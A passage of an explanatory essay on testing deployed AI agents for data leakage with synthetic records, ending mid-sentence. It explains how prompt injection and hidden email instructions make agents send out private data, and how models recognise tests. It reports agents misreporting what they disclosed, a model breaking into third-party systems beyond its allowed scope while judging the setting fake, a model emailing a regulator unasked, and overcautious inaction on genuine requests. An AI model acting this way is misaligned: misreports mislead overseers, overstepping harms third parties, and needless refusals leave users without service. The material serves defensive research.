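# Synthetic Data and Limited Disclosure in Published Security Research on Deployed AI Systems

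## What leakage tests and disclosure decisions involve

Security researchers look for weaknesses in computer systems so that someone can fix them before criminals exploit them. Some study deployed AI systems, meaning models and agents that the public or paying customers already use. A common worry about these systems is leakage, in which a system reveals information to someone who should not have it. Testing for leakage can expose the data whose safety the researcher is checking, and attackers can learn from the published findings.

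In an invented example, a bank uses an AI support agent to answer customers' questions on its website. The agent is a language model that can also look up accounts, search the bank's internal documents, read the support mailbox and send replies. A software company (the developer) built it and sells it to the bank and several dozen other businesses. One of the bank's customers, a researcher, asks the agent about a late card, and the reply mentions a street she has never lived on. She suspects that a determined person could get other customers' records out of the agent.

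A researcher testing whether an AI agent leaks data has to decide what data to test with. She could press the live agent until it produces a stranger's records, which would confirm the leak but leave her in possession of those records. She could use only her own account and that of a friend who agrees to take part. Or she could obtain a separate copy of the agent, or build a close imitation, and fill it with synthetic data, meaning invented records that look real but describe no actual person or company.

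If the suspicion proves right, she has to decide what to publish, and when. The established practice in security is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the developer first, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. This practice doesn't settle how much the paper should contain. The paper could include the tooling, meaning the working prompts, code or trained models that let someone run the attack without rebuilding it, or it could explain only what the weakness is and why it exists. Researchers disagree about the test data and about the tooling, and both disagreements depend partly on how the records leaked.

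### Two routes by which data escapes

Suppose the developer trained the agent's underlying model further on thousands of the bank's past support conversations, a step called fine-tuning. Language models memorize parts of their training data during both initial training and fine-tuning, according to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), so an attacker may be able to extract a passage more or less as a customer typed it. A subtler threat is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the developer had trained the model only on conversations with customers in arrears, learning that someone's conversation was among them would reveal the debt.

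The other route for leaks is the data that the agent can reach while it works, which the model need not have memorized. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes a shift from models that only answered users' questions to systems that query databases, retrieve documents, call other software and keep notes between sessions. In the older setting, a company could enforce privacy in one place by filtering the answer, but an agent has no single checkpoint like that.

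When a customer asks the bank's agent why a shop declined her card, the agent can expose customer data at several steps. Its database query may be too broad and return other people's rows along with hers. Its search of the bank's document store may retrieve another customer's complaint letter because the wording resembles her question. If it saves a note about the exchange, the note can appear weeks later in someone else's session. A filter on the agent's reply would catch a stranger's account number there but miss one that the agent had already put into an email or passed to another program. The agent probably also has wider permissions than any one request needs, because the bank set it up to serve every customer, so a misdirected agent can reach far more than the data of the person it is talking to.

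Attackers can cause leakage deliberately through prompt injection or jailbreaks. In prompt injection, an attacker who may never talk to the AI system directly hides instructions in material it reads, such as an email to the bank's support mailbox, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. Lahjouji and Colaco cite work in which untrusted data and tools hijacked agents into sending out information they could access.

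A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block. At the bank, the attacker would be the person typing in the chat window, trying to get the agent to break a rule such as the one limiting it to the logged-in user's account.

Leakage also happens with no attacker at all, as with the street name in the researcher's chat.

For someone planning a test, the important difference between the routes is where the data sits. An agent's documents, mailbox and databases lie outside the model, so a tester with a copy of the system can replace every real record with an invented one and leave the agent otherwise unchanged. Memorized training data can't be replaced this way because it is already part of the model that customers use, so any successful extraction yields real data. To fix a leak, a developer can narrow an agent's permissions in an afternoon, but removing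 a memorized conversation may mean training the model again.

Research has not followed this shift. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 92% dealt with either memorization of training data or cryptographic protection for users' chats. The remaining 8% or so covered leakage through agents and two other problems, both involving the use of AI to infer or piece together facts about people. Part of the reason is that agents with access to mailboxes and databases hardly existed for most of the decade. But testing tools are still scarce. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent under one privacy policy across all the kinds of data it handles. A researcher who suspects that a particular agent leaks data will probably have to design her own test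 and decide what data to use in it.

### Who stands to gain or lose

Security researchers increasingly start disclosure decisions with a stakeholder analysis, a list of everyone the work might affect and how. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a stakeholder as any person or institution that can influence a system or the study of it, or that is affected by either. It separates direct stakeholders, who take part in the research or whose data it uses, from indirect ones, who are affected later by its consequences.

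The bank's customers come first among those a test could harm, because they own the data, would suffer the fraud, and have not been consulted. The bank and its staff come next. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's four leading conferences, lists reading confidential information, overwriting data, and wasting employees' time among the possible harms of testing live systems. If the researcher probes the live agent at night, the bank's fraud team may spend until morning investigating her.

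The developer has to repair the product and wants to protect its reputation. The other businesses that bought the agent have the same weakness as the bank and won't know unless someone tells them. Other developers who connected a model to a mailbox and a customer database in the same way may also have the flaw, and could first learn of it from a clear published account of why this agent leaked. Defenders, who write filters and monitor systems, want enough detail to recognize the attack, but attackers want the same detail. Other researchers need to check the claim and build on it. The researcher who found the leak may face a lawsuit or lose her account.

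Attackers belong on the list even though no one wishes to serve them. Davis and colleagues point out that security differs from most sciences because its readers adapt. Attackers can respond to a published defence by finding new ways around it, and a published attack can inspire someone to use it before any defence is in place. This makes the list hard to finish. The researcher can count the bank's customers, but she cannot count the companies with a similar agent or know how many of them would read her paper and act on it.

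### The Menlo Report

The best-known ethical guide for this kind of work is *The Menlo Report* (2012), by David Dittrich, Erin Kenneally and a working group of academics, lawyers and officials. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an argument among computer network researchers around 2009 over whether it was acceptable to infiltrate botnets, which are large groups of hijacked computers under criminal control. *The Menlo Report* took three principles from the Belmont Report, the American guide to ethical research on human beings in medicine and psychology, and added a fourth.

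Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, which normally requires their informed consent. It also covers people whom the research affects but does not target, such as the bank's customers. Asking all of them is hardly possible, but the report lets a review board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm people's rights, the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and people receive an explanation afterwards where appropriate. Trying to get strangers' records from the live agent would be unlikely to meet these conditions. Reading someone's bank details is more than a minimal risk, and it is hard to argue that there was no other way when researchers could use synthetic data or test with consenting friends. The bank could agree on its customers' behalf, since the report accepts that a platform's owner may sometimes do this for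 its users.

Under the principle of beneficence, the researcher should avoid harm, maximize benefits and minimize harms, and assess both systematically. Only benefits to society count, so she cannot weigh a publication on her CV against a customer's privacy. Beneficence also applies to the paper, so she should consider how malicious readers might use it and whether that harm could outweigh the good. Even a careful test may turn up a real record, so she should decide beforehand whom to call and how to protect and then destroy the data.

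Under the principle of justice, the burdens and benefits of research should fall fairly, and researchers should not pick targets merely for convenience. It would be unfair to test a small credit union's agent only because the credit union has no lawyers. Justice also applies to publication, because customers bear the risk if a researcher publishes a weakness before the developer ships a fix. Dittrich, Kenneally and their colleagues describe the benefits of disclosing a weakness as "a function of time", because attackers may exploit the information faster than others can repair the damage.

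Respect for law and public interest, the added principle, covers legal compliance, openness about methods and results, and accountability. A review board's waiver does not protect the researcher from privacy or trespass statutes that forbid access without the owner's permission, so she needs to read the bank's terms and the relevant law herself. While caution favours withholding, openness favours disclosure, so she should document what she did and make data and results available, subject to controls that beneficence justifies. This leaves the hardest part of her decision about tooling to her own judgement.

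A researcher can't count on her university's ethics board to decide for her, because it may not review the work at all. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one case as setting off much of the recent debate. Researchers tested whether they could slip flawed code into Linux, the widely used open-source operating system, without the volunteer developers' consent. Their board classed the work as not involving human subjects, and the researchers later withdrew the paper after wide criticism. The bank test has no participants, only software and records, so a board might class it the same way. A better question for such cases, from *The Menlo Report*, is whether the work could harm people, whoever its official subject may be.

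The US Department of Homeland Security, which funded the report, has marked it as archived without naming a replacement, as Sri Ramulu and colleagues note. Yet the 2027 calls for papers of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and NDSS, two of the four leading conferences, still encourage authors to review it. Of 1,154 papers from the four conferences in 2024, Sri Ramulu and colleagues found only 36 that mentioned the report, against 251 that discussed something matching one of its principles. Another 839 did not discuss ethics, though most of those were theoretical papers or proposals for better systems, with no particular victim.

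### Weighing the choices

The four principles can conflict, and the report gives no formula for ranking them. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) explains to security researchers two standard ways philosophers approach such conflicts.

Consequentialist ethics judges a decision by its results. The researcher would estimate the harms and benefits of each option for everyone on her list and choose the one with the best balance.

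Deontological ethics starts from duties and rights, such as a customer's right to privacy or to make her own choices. An action that violates such a right can be wrong even when its results are good.

Respecting people's rights and preventing harm often lead to the same disclosure decision, but Kohno and colleagues constructed a case in which they conflict. Researchers find a weakness in a wireless medical implant whose maker has gone out of business, so no one can repair it, and the case stipulates that nobody will ever exploit the weakness. Telling patients respects their right to know about a device in their own bodies, but it may frighten some of them into having the implant removed, and they would lose its medical benefit for no gain in safety. The stipulations are deliberately unrealistic, to remove the usual excuse that the facts are uncertain.

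Reasoning from consequences and reasoning from rights can also lead to different answers in the bank case. Suppose the researcher demonstrates the leak on synthetic data and the developer dismisses the result as an artifact of that data. She believes that viewing one real record once, then deleting it, would force a repair that protects two million customers. If she reasons from consequences, she might well look at the record, though she would first have to ask whether a test between her own account and her friend's would persuade the developer just as well. If she reasons from rights, she would not look, because the customer never agreed to it.

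For a consequentialist, whether the researcher should release the tooling depends on whether it would help defenders more than attackers, which is an empirical question. On a rights-based view, customers have a strong claim to know that their bank's agent leaks data, but it is hard to see how that claim extends to the working prompts.

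## Testing for leakage with synthetic data

The customer who suspects her bank's support agent of leaking data can test it with synthetic records. If the agent reveals an invented person's overdraft, no real customer is harmed, and she needs no one's consent. Because she wrote every record, she can also check whether a detail the agent gives appears in them. When the live agent mentioned a street she had never lived on, she couldn't tell whether it came from another customer's file or the model had made it up.

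Researchers can also publish invented records with the paper, which they could hardly do with real bank statements. Others can then download the records, repeat the test on a newer model and compare the number of leaks. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, published 1,000 test cases for AI agents and the scoring code, and estimated that rerunning everything would cost $400 to $600.

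A developer can measure how well a fix works by repeating the same test. In many of these test cases, one agent hands work to another, and their messages often include private details that the job doesn't need. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 120 cases with and without a filter on what the agents passed to each other or saved in shared memory. The filter cut leakage inside the system from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion also fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

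### Building the test

The tester first needs somewhere to run the agent without reaching other people's data. On a live product, that means her own account and perhaps a friend's. This tests the product customers use, but she can plant data only where an account holder can put it. For instance, she can write to a bank's support mailbox but can't add fifty fictitious customers to its database. With a copy of the agent, or a close imitation, she can fill the database, the document store and the mailbox as she likes.

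*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test for which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea built imitations of this kind. The institutes ran local copies of software that office agents commonly use, such as file stores, databases and email, and filled them with invented companies and staff. Because most of the software ran locally, the agents were less likely to do lasting damage, and the testers could set the dates on documents to fit each test scenario. The testers found the workplace chat service Slack hard to imitate, so they connected the agents to a real workspace, where real users could see the agents' posts.

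Next the tester writes the records and decides, for each task, which facts the agent may use and which it must keep to itself. Without that list, the tester couldn't tell a leak from a useful answer, since the bank's agent is supposed to tell a customer her own balance. In a typical AgentLeak case, the private file held 29 fields, such as a diagnosis, a salary or an account number, and the task required only three. Two professionals from the relevant industry, for example a healthcare compliance officer, rated how necessary each field was. A field went on the allowed list only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it.

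The agent then needs an ordinary job that involves the private data, such as explaining to an invented customer why a shop declined her card. To test for prompt injection, the researcher also places hostile instructions in something the agent will read, and to test for jailbreaks she plays the hostile user herself. She should also run the same jobs with no attack, so that she doesn't blame the attacker for leaks that happen anyway. Half of the AgentLeak cases contained no attack, and in those cases private data appeared in the messages between agents 69.3% of the time, compared with 66.3% with the strongest attackers.

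Finally, she scores what the agent did, because its own account may be wrong. In one refund task in the Singapore and Korea test, an agent noted that company policy forbade telling the customer about her internal risk rating. It then included the rating in its reply to her, but reported that it had not revealed the rating. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents give passwords to fake websites, avoided this problem by logging everything that arrived at the sites and comparing it with the planted values.

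An agent that does nothing never leaks, so scoring also has to distinguish safe behaviour from inaction. Baek and colleagues excluded a safety check if the agent had not reached the step where it could have leaked something, which removed 19.1% of the checks for one model in one set of runs. Ahmed and colleagues paired every fake website with a genuine one and counted how often the agent failed to sign in where it should have.

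### Choosing what to plant

The simplest thing to plant is a canary, such as a made-up, meaningless reference code in one invented customer's notes. Nothing else in the system contains the code, so if it appears in a reply, the agent has leaked from those notes. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' validation test, searching for canaries produced no false alarms but caught only 8% of the leaks, because agents seldom copied the markers out. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that models have learned to suppress such obvious strings. Agents may also leave the code out when summarizing a file because it means nothing.

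Format-valid fakes are invented identifiers that obey the rules of real ones. They matter because software may reject a malformed number, and filters that look for card numbers in outgoing messages check the format. A card number has to pass the Luhn check, a sum that catches typing errors. The check doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. In 5555 5555 5555 4444, a number that payment companies publish for testing, the doubled digits are two 4s, which become 8 each, and six 5s, which become 10 and then 1 each, making 22. The remaining digits, two 4s and six 5s, add up to 38. The total is 60, so the number passes. With a final 5 instead of a 4, the total would be 61 and the number would fail.

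One in ten random strings of digits passes the Luhn check, so passing it doesn't show that a card exists. But a random number in a valid format may belong to someone, and for US Social Security numbers the chance is high. These have nine digits in three groups. The Social Security Administration never issues a number whose first group is 000, 666 or 900 and above, or whose second or third group is all zeros. That leaves 898 × 99 × 9,999 possible numbers, or about 889 million. The agency has issued more than 450 million since 1936 and doesn't reassign a number when its holder dies. A random number that follows these rules has about an even chance of belonging to a real person, living or dead, and a list of ten almost certainly includes at least one.

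A generated Social Security number that happens to be real reveals little about its holder when paired with an invented name. It can still cause harm if the agent submits it to a live credit check, or if someone later searches a published dataset for the number and finds an invented debt or diagnosis beside it. El Yagoubi and colleagues generated numbers with valid first groups, so their cases probably contain some real ones. A tester can avoid this by using a first group that the Social Security Administration never issues, such as 666. These numbers are less realistic, so some software will reject them, and a model may notice that they are fake and recognize the test, which is called evaluation awareness.

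Ahmed and colleagues put safety ahead of realism. They invented every password and personal identifier for the test and gave each an explicit prefix, so that anyone who later found one would know it was fake. All the companies were fictional. Their web addresses used domain names that internet standards reserve for testing and nobody can register, and IP addresses reserved for documentation. The whole test ran on the researchers' own machine, with no outside network connection.

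The closed network protects people even when the planted data is harmless, because agents don't always use the addresses they receive. In an onboarding task in the Singapore and Korea test, some agents guessed a new employee's email address instead of looking it up. Their guesses included several plausible addresses at domains the testers hadn't chosen, and such an address may belong to a stranger. The same risk arises when researchers reuse test material. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025), a study of a fictitious bank's agent, gave the imaginary attacker an ordinary Gmail address. The study's email tool was simulated, so no messages reached that address, but someone who repeated the test with a working email account could send messages to whoever owns it.

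Some leaks contain neither a canary nor a recognizable number. El Yagoubi and colleagues also planted plain facts, and found agents writing that a patient was being treated for diabetes where the file held a diagnostic code. Such paraphrases made up 82% of the 226 leaks they classified, but these came from a small part of the runs that leaked, so the exact share is uncertain. Finding paraphrases requires a person or another language model to judge the text. Their judge missed 7.4% of the leaks in a labelled sample and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless passages.

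Canaries can also show whether a model has memorized training data, if someone plants them before training. Before fine-tuning a model on support conversations, a developer can add a few invented ones and later check whether the model reproduces them. An outside researcher can't do this to a model that is already on sale.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the researcher runs 300 trials on a copy of the bank's agent and finds no leaks. If the agent leaked in 1% of conversations, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. At a leak rate of 2% that chance falls to about 0.2%, and at 0.5% it rises to 22%.

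After 300 trials without a leak, the 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, which is just under 1%. Any higher rate would produce 300 clean trials less than 5% of the time. The researcher can't honestly report that the agent doesn't leak, because the true rate could still be about 1%. If the bank's agent handles 10,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean about 100 leaks a day. For any large number of clean trials, the limit is roughly 3 divided by that number, so she would need about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

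This calculation assumes that the agent reached the risky step in every trial. If it failed to do so in 19% of them, as one model did in the Singapore and Korea test, she has only 243 useful trials and the limit rises to 1.2%. A weak detector raises the limit much more. Suppose she had searched only for canaries, and the bank agent's leaks took the same mix of forms as those in the AgentLeak validation test, where canary matching caught 8%. Then 300 trials without a match would still allow a true leak rate of about 12%.

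The trials also have to resemble the conversations the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Three hundred repetitions of one question show only how the agent handles that question. A 1% limit on the leak rate for ordinary customers doesn't apply to an attacker, who looks for a wording that works and then keeps using it.

One confirmed leak of planted data proves that the agent can leak, which is usually enough to report to the developer. Several leaks let the researcher estimate how often it happens. Six leaks in 300 trials give a best estimate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. She can also look for a pattern. If all six leaks came from the document search and none from the database, the developer knows where to start. If all six involved the same planted letter, the problem may be peculiar to that letter. After the developer changes the agent, 300 new trials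 without a leak would be good evidence that the fix helped, because an agent still leaking at 2% would produce that result only about once in 400 such sets of trials.

### What synthetic tests have found

El Yagoubi and colleagues ran their 1,000 cases, divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, on five models released in 2024. Each model handled each case twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator handing work to a second agent. After the researchers discarded incomplete runs, 4,979 pairs of runs remained. Private data appeared in the final reply in 43.2% of the single-agent runs and 27.2% of the two-agent runs. But it appeared in the messages between the agents in 68.8% of the two-agent runs, and in the shared memory in 46.7%.

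In 2,076 of the two-agent runs, private data leaked inside the system but not in the final reply. An auditor who read only the replies would have missed the leak in about three in five of the runs that leaked anywhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues count a field as leaked if the task didn't require it, even if it only passed between a company's own agents, and they don't claim that this is a breach. The figure for final replies is closer to what a bank customer would call a leak.

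Alizadeh and colleagues studied leaks that an attacker causes. In AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents against prompt injection, they gave a fictitious bank's agent 16 ordinary customer tasks. Hidden instructions in the material it read told it to email the attacker personal data it had seen during the task. Across six models, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time on average. Most models refused to send a password when the attacker asked for nothing else, but they sent account balances and home addresses much more readily.

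They then used language models to help invent more banking services and customer data, which brought the number of tasks to 48. They tested only GPT-4o on this larger set, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. Repeating the customer's request to the agent after every step had stopped all the attacks in the original 16 tasks, but it was much less effective in the larger set, where no defence stopped every attack. A developer who relied on the smaller test would have overestimated how well this defence worked.

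Ahmed and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They built 15 fictional services, such as banks, shops and health providers, and gave the agents invented account details for each. All seven models leaked. When the user supplied a link to a fake site and asked the agent to sign in, the leak rate ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. Agents leaked less when their job was only to sort an inbox and nobody had asked them to sign in to anything. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8% in that setting, but it also failed to act on 88.3% of the genuine requests, so much of its apparent safety came from inaction.

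Another experiment in the same study put fake links in messages about real needs, such as a bill the user owed. The agent could ignore the link and sign in through a trusted address from its records or an earlier email. The best model did this without leaking in 27.7% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked nothing, but it never signed in through a trusted address.

The Singapore and Korea test involved no attackers. Each institute designed six office or household tasks, such as welcoming new staff, processing refunds, booking flights and writing a public help page from internal records. Both institutes then ran all 12 tasks ten times on each of the same three models, which Baek and colleagues don't name, for 720 runs in total. Another model played the user and judged the results against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email disclosed an API key (a password for software). People checked a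 tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria for Singapore's runs and 95.6% for Korea's.

Agents met most of the individual criteria, but only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the tasks and the institute. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop, who the supplier was and what it charged. In Singapore's runs, two of the models handled this task correctly every time but never safely, while the third always kept the supplier's details private.

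The two institutes had agreed on the tasks and criteria but built their software separately, and their results differed. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the safest model's runs were fully correct and safe 58.3% of the time in Singapore and 35.0% in Korea. That gap is a good reason not to read much into differences of a few percentage points in any test of this kind. The four studies also shouldn't be ranked by their headline numbers, because one counts unnecessary sharing between agents and another counts passwords typed into a fake website.

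### Testing a live product from one's own account

Some leaks depend on how the developer runs the finished product, and an imitation might not reproduce them. One example is ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), an advisory from the security company that found it, the flaw affected users who had connected the agent to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and when the user later gave the agent an ordinary task, the agent would send private data from the inbox to the attacker. The victim did not have to click anything. The data left directly from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer had little chance of detecting the leak.

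Testing for ShadowLeak did not require access to a stranger's mailbox. A tester can open a new mailbox, fill it with invented messages that contain canaries, connect it to the agent and see whether any of the planted data gets out. Using her own account limits whose data is at risk, but she is still attacking a company's servers, which its terms may forbid. The test can still be worthwhile because it uses the real product, so the developer can't dismiss the result as a quirk of an imitation. Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

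### When synthetic records come from real ones

Synthetic data is much less safe when it is made from real records. Suppose the bank wants realistic test data and trains a generator on the files of customers in arrears. A generator is a model that learns the patterns in a table and produces new rows like them. One of those customers is a lighthouse keeper. If the generator produces a lighthouse keeper, even with a different age, address and balance, anyone who knows that the bank has only one such customer can guess that he is behind on his payments.

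In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) found a case like this. They trained generators on a public sample of the 1994 US census in which exactly one person's native country was recorded as "Holland-Netherlands". The country appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when that person's record was in the training data, and in none when it wasn't. A reader who saw it in a synthetic dataset could conclude that this person was in the training data.

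Companies and researchers often check for such leaks by measuring the distance to the closest record. For each synthetic row, they find the most similar real row in the training data and add up the differences between the two, column by column. They do the same for a set of real rows left out of the training data, and compare the closest 5% of each group. If the synthetic rows are no closer to the training data than the left-out rows are, they consider the dataset private.

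The check is a poor safeguard because it measures overall similarity, and a single distinctive value can identify a person. The census sample has 15 columns, so a row that shares only the rare country with the real person still counts as very different from that person's record. In the experiment, the rows containing the country weren't the closest ones to that record, and every dataset from that generator passed the check. The check also evaluates the dataset as a whole, so it can miss a serious risk to one person.

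To see how often this happens, Yao and colleagues tried membership inference on individual records. They scored the attempts on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is always right. For one combination of generator and data, they tested all 1,000 training records. Every synthetic dataset passed the distance check, yet the score reached at least 0.6 for 200 of the records and at least 0.8 for 54. Changing the cut-off didn't help, and the average distance showed no relation to the risk. The attack takes a lot of computation because it involves training a thousand imitation generators on similar data for each record, whereas a reader can spot the lone lighthouse keeper without any computation.

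Counting matches with real people can also mislead by exaggerating the leak. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) point out that a generator sometimes produces a real person's details by chance, much as a random Social Security number often belongs to someone. They suggest splitting the real records in two, training the generator on one part and counting how many rare details from each part appear in its output. Matches with the unseen part can't come from training on those records, so they show how many matches to expect by chance. In a finance dataset, 271 of 763 apparent leaks of personal details were coincidences. The rest still point to a real leak, and even a coincidental match may matter to the person whose phone number appears.

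A generator can also reveal groups of similar people without copying anyone's record. In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025) drew many rows from generators and looked for clusters. The cluster centres tended to be close to real records, even for some generators trained with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to limit the influence of any one person's data. The researchers scored the attack by how close the centres were to real records. This is weaker evidence than a membership test, because a generator that has learned only general patterns will also produce rows close to some real records.

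This objection doesn't apply to a researcher who writes her records from scratch, using only the bank's list of fields and the rules for valid formats. If she asks a language model to write them, she should search its output for real people's names and numbers, because the model may have memorized personal details from the web. Anonymized records, such as the 2,202 clinical notes El Yagoubi and colleagues used to check their leak detector against realistic text, also carry a risk. Mustaquim and colleagues recall that in 2006 the internet company AOL published search logs it thought were anonymous, and journalists linked some of them to real people within days.

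## Whether synthetic tests predict leakage of real data

If a copy of the bank's agent reveals an invented customer's details in 2% of trials, the agent itself could leak real customers' details more or less often. The model may recognize the setting as a test and behave differently, and invented records are usually tidier than a bank's own files. Filling the agent's database with invented customers also can't show whether the model memorized real conversations during fine-tuning.

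### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness can make a measured leak rate too low or too high. A model that identifies a conversation as a safety test may guard the records more closely than it would with a real customer, which lowers the rate. If it identifies the customers as invented, it may treat their details as harmless to share, which raises the rate.

Both effects have appeared in simulated hacking exercises, which test a different kind of misbehaviour from leakage. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported on an exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. In all of those runs, its reasoning described the setting or the people in it as fake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe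 the opposite effect in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, an inquiry by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in their simulated replay of a real incident. They suspect that it held back partly because it reasoned more often that it might be being tested.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected logs of AISI staff working with the coding agent Claude Code and had a language model summarize each session as a task. The tested models then carried out these tasks in a simulation, with another model playing the user and the surrounding software. The researchers showed each model a real transcript beside a simulated one and asked which was more likely to come from a test. The best of the three models, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5,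 was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two did worse than chance.

The models were much more accurate when the simulated task gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues attribute this to the task rather than the simulation, because the models' reasoning often mentioned how sensitive the work was. They argue that such suspicion need not spoil a test if the same task would raise the same suspicion in real use. At the bank, a user who demands a stranger's balance may look like a tester, but a real thief would send the same message. The misleading clues are those that only a test contains, such as a Social Security number beginning with 666. The near-chance result also comes from one institute's coding sessions, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a support chat would contain different clues.

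Models spot less careful simulations far more easily. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays everyone and everything in it except the model under test. They measured how often the tested model ranked a simulated transcript as more realistic than a real one. A perfect imitation would win about half of these comparisons. Petri's transcripts won 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 1% with GPT-5.5. The researchers then had Petri draft several versions of each move, revise them using criticism from a copy of the tested model, and keep the version that the copy rated most realistic. The win rates rose to 26% and 6%. In coding tasks, running the tested model inside the agent software that customers use raised Sonnet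 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, and combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

More realistic tests also changed the models' scores for worrying behaviour. Across 149 scenarios, scores rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5, so testing with only the crude scenarios would have understated the problem in three models and overstated it in one. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when a crude scenario made them obvious, but often went along when similar requests arose gradually in routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's worst behaviour, such as emailing a regulator unasked, had depended on heavy-handed scenarios, which the realistic versions toned down. Some scenarios drifted from their original purpose as they became more lifelike, but GPT-5.5's score fell even in those that didn't.

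Testers can also start from a real session and invent only the ending. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut public recordings of coding sessions partway through and had a model play the user from there. When compared with other real transcripts, a judge model preferred these 42% of the time, the original sessions 43%, and scenarios invented from scratch 29%. The close match between the first two figures is based on 90 tests drawn from only ten sessions. In the full set of 900 tests, no agent stated outright that it was under evaluation, and five expressed some doubt.

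### Records that are too tidy

Real files contain mistakes and coincidences that a tester is unlikely to invent. A bank may have two customers called Maria Lopez, a letter scanned into the wrong folder, or a staff note that quotes one customer's complaint in another's record. Any of these can lead an agent to give one customer's details to another. A tester who writes fifty clean records leaves these cases out, so the leak rate she measures will be too low.

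Clean records can also raise the rate. If every invented file has a field called "internal risk rating" next to the facts the agent needs, the agent can copy the rating in one step. In the bank's real files, the rating might be in a scanned report that the agent never opens.

The tester can fix part of this with little effort by asking the bank's staff what goes wrong in their files and recreating those errors in records of invented people, though the method covers only the errors someone has noticed.

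### What canaries predict about other training data

Canaries planted before fine-tuning are a useful guide to leakage of real conversations only if both are about as likely to leak, which depends on what the canaries look like and who is attacking.

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on film reviews or news articles with canaries mixed in, then had it write a synthetic dataset of the same size. They tested whether an attacker who saw only that dataset could tell which canaries had been in the training data. With film reviews, the attack scored 0.74 on canaries taken from genuine reviews and 0.62 on unusual text written by a model, where 0.5 is guessing. With news articles the gap was smaller, 0.68 against 0.65. The score fell towards 0.5 as the canaries came closer to random strings, probably because random strings don't belong in film reviews,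 so a model asked to write reviews leaves them out even if it has memorized them.

The order reverses when the attacker can query the model and see the probabilities it gives to each word. Genuine reviews then scored 0.91 and the unusual text 0.999, because models memorize unusual text more distinctly. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position: Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data*, cite this work for the claim that canaries resembling the training data leak at far higher rates than random strings. That is true only when the attacker sees nothing but the released text. The bank's customers can question the agent but see only its replies, so they are in neither position.

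Researchers at Google made the closest comparison so far between real and invented records. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned a model on the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They planted several kinds of canary in otherwise identical training runs:

- genuine Enron emails that were not in the training set
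- random strings
- a template filled with fake names, ages, addresses and phone numbers
- emails written by a language model on settings that made its wording unusual

For each kind of canary, the researchers used 3,000 in training and kept another 3,000 out as a control. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens (word fragments) of each canary and checked whether it could produce the next ten.

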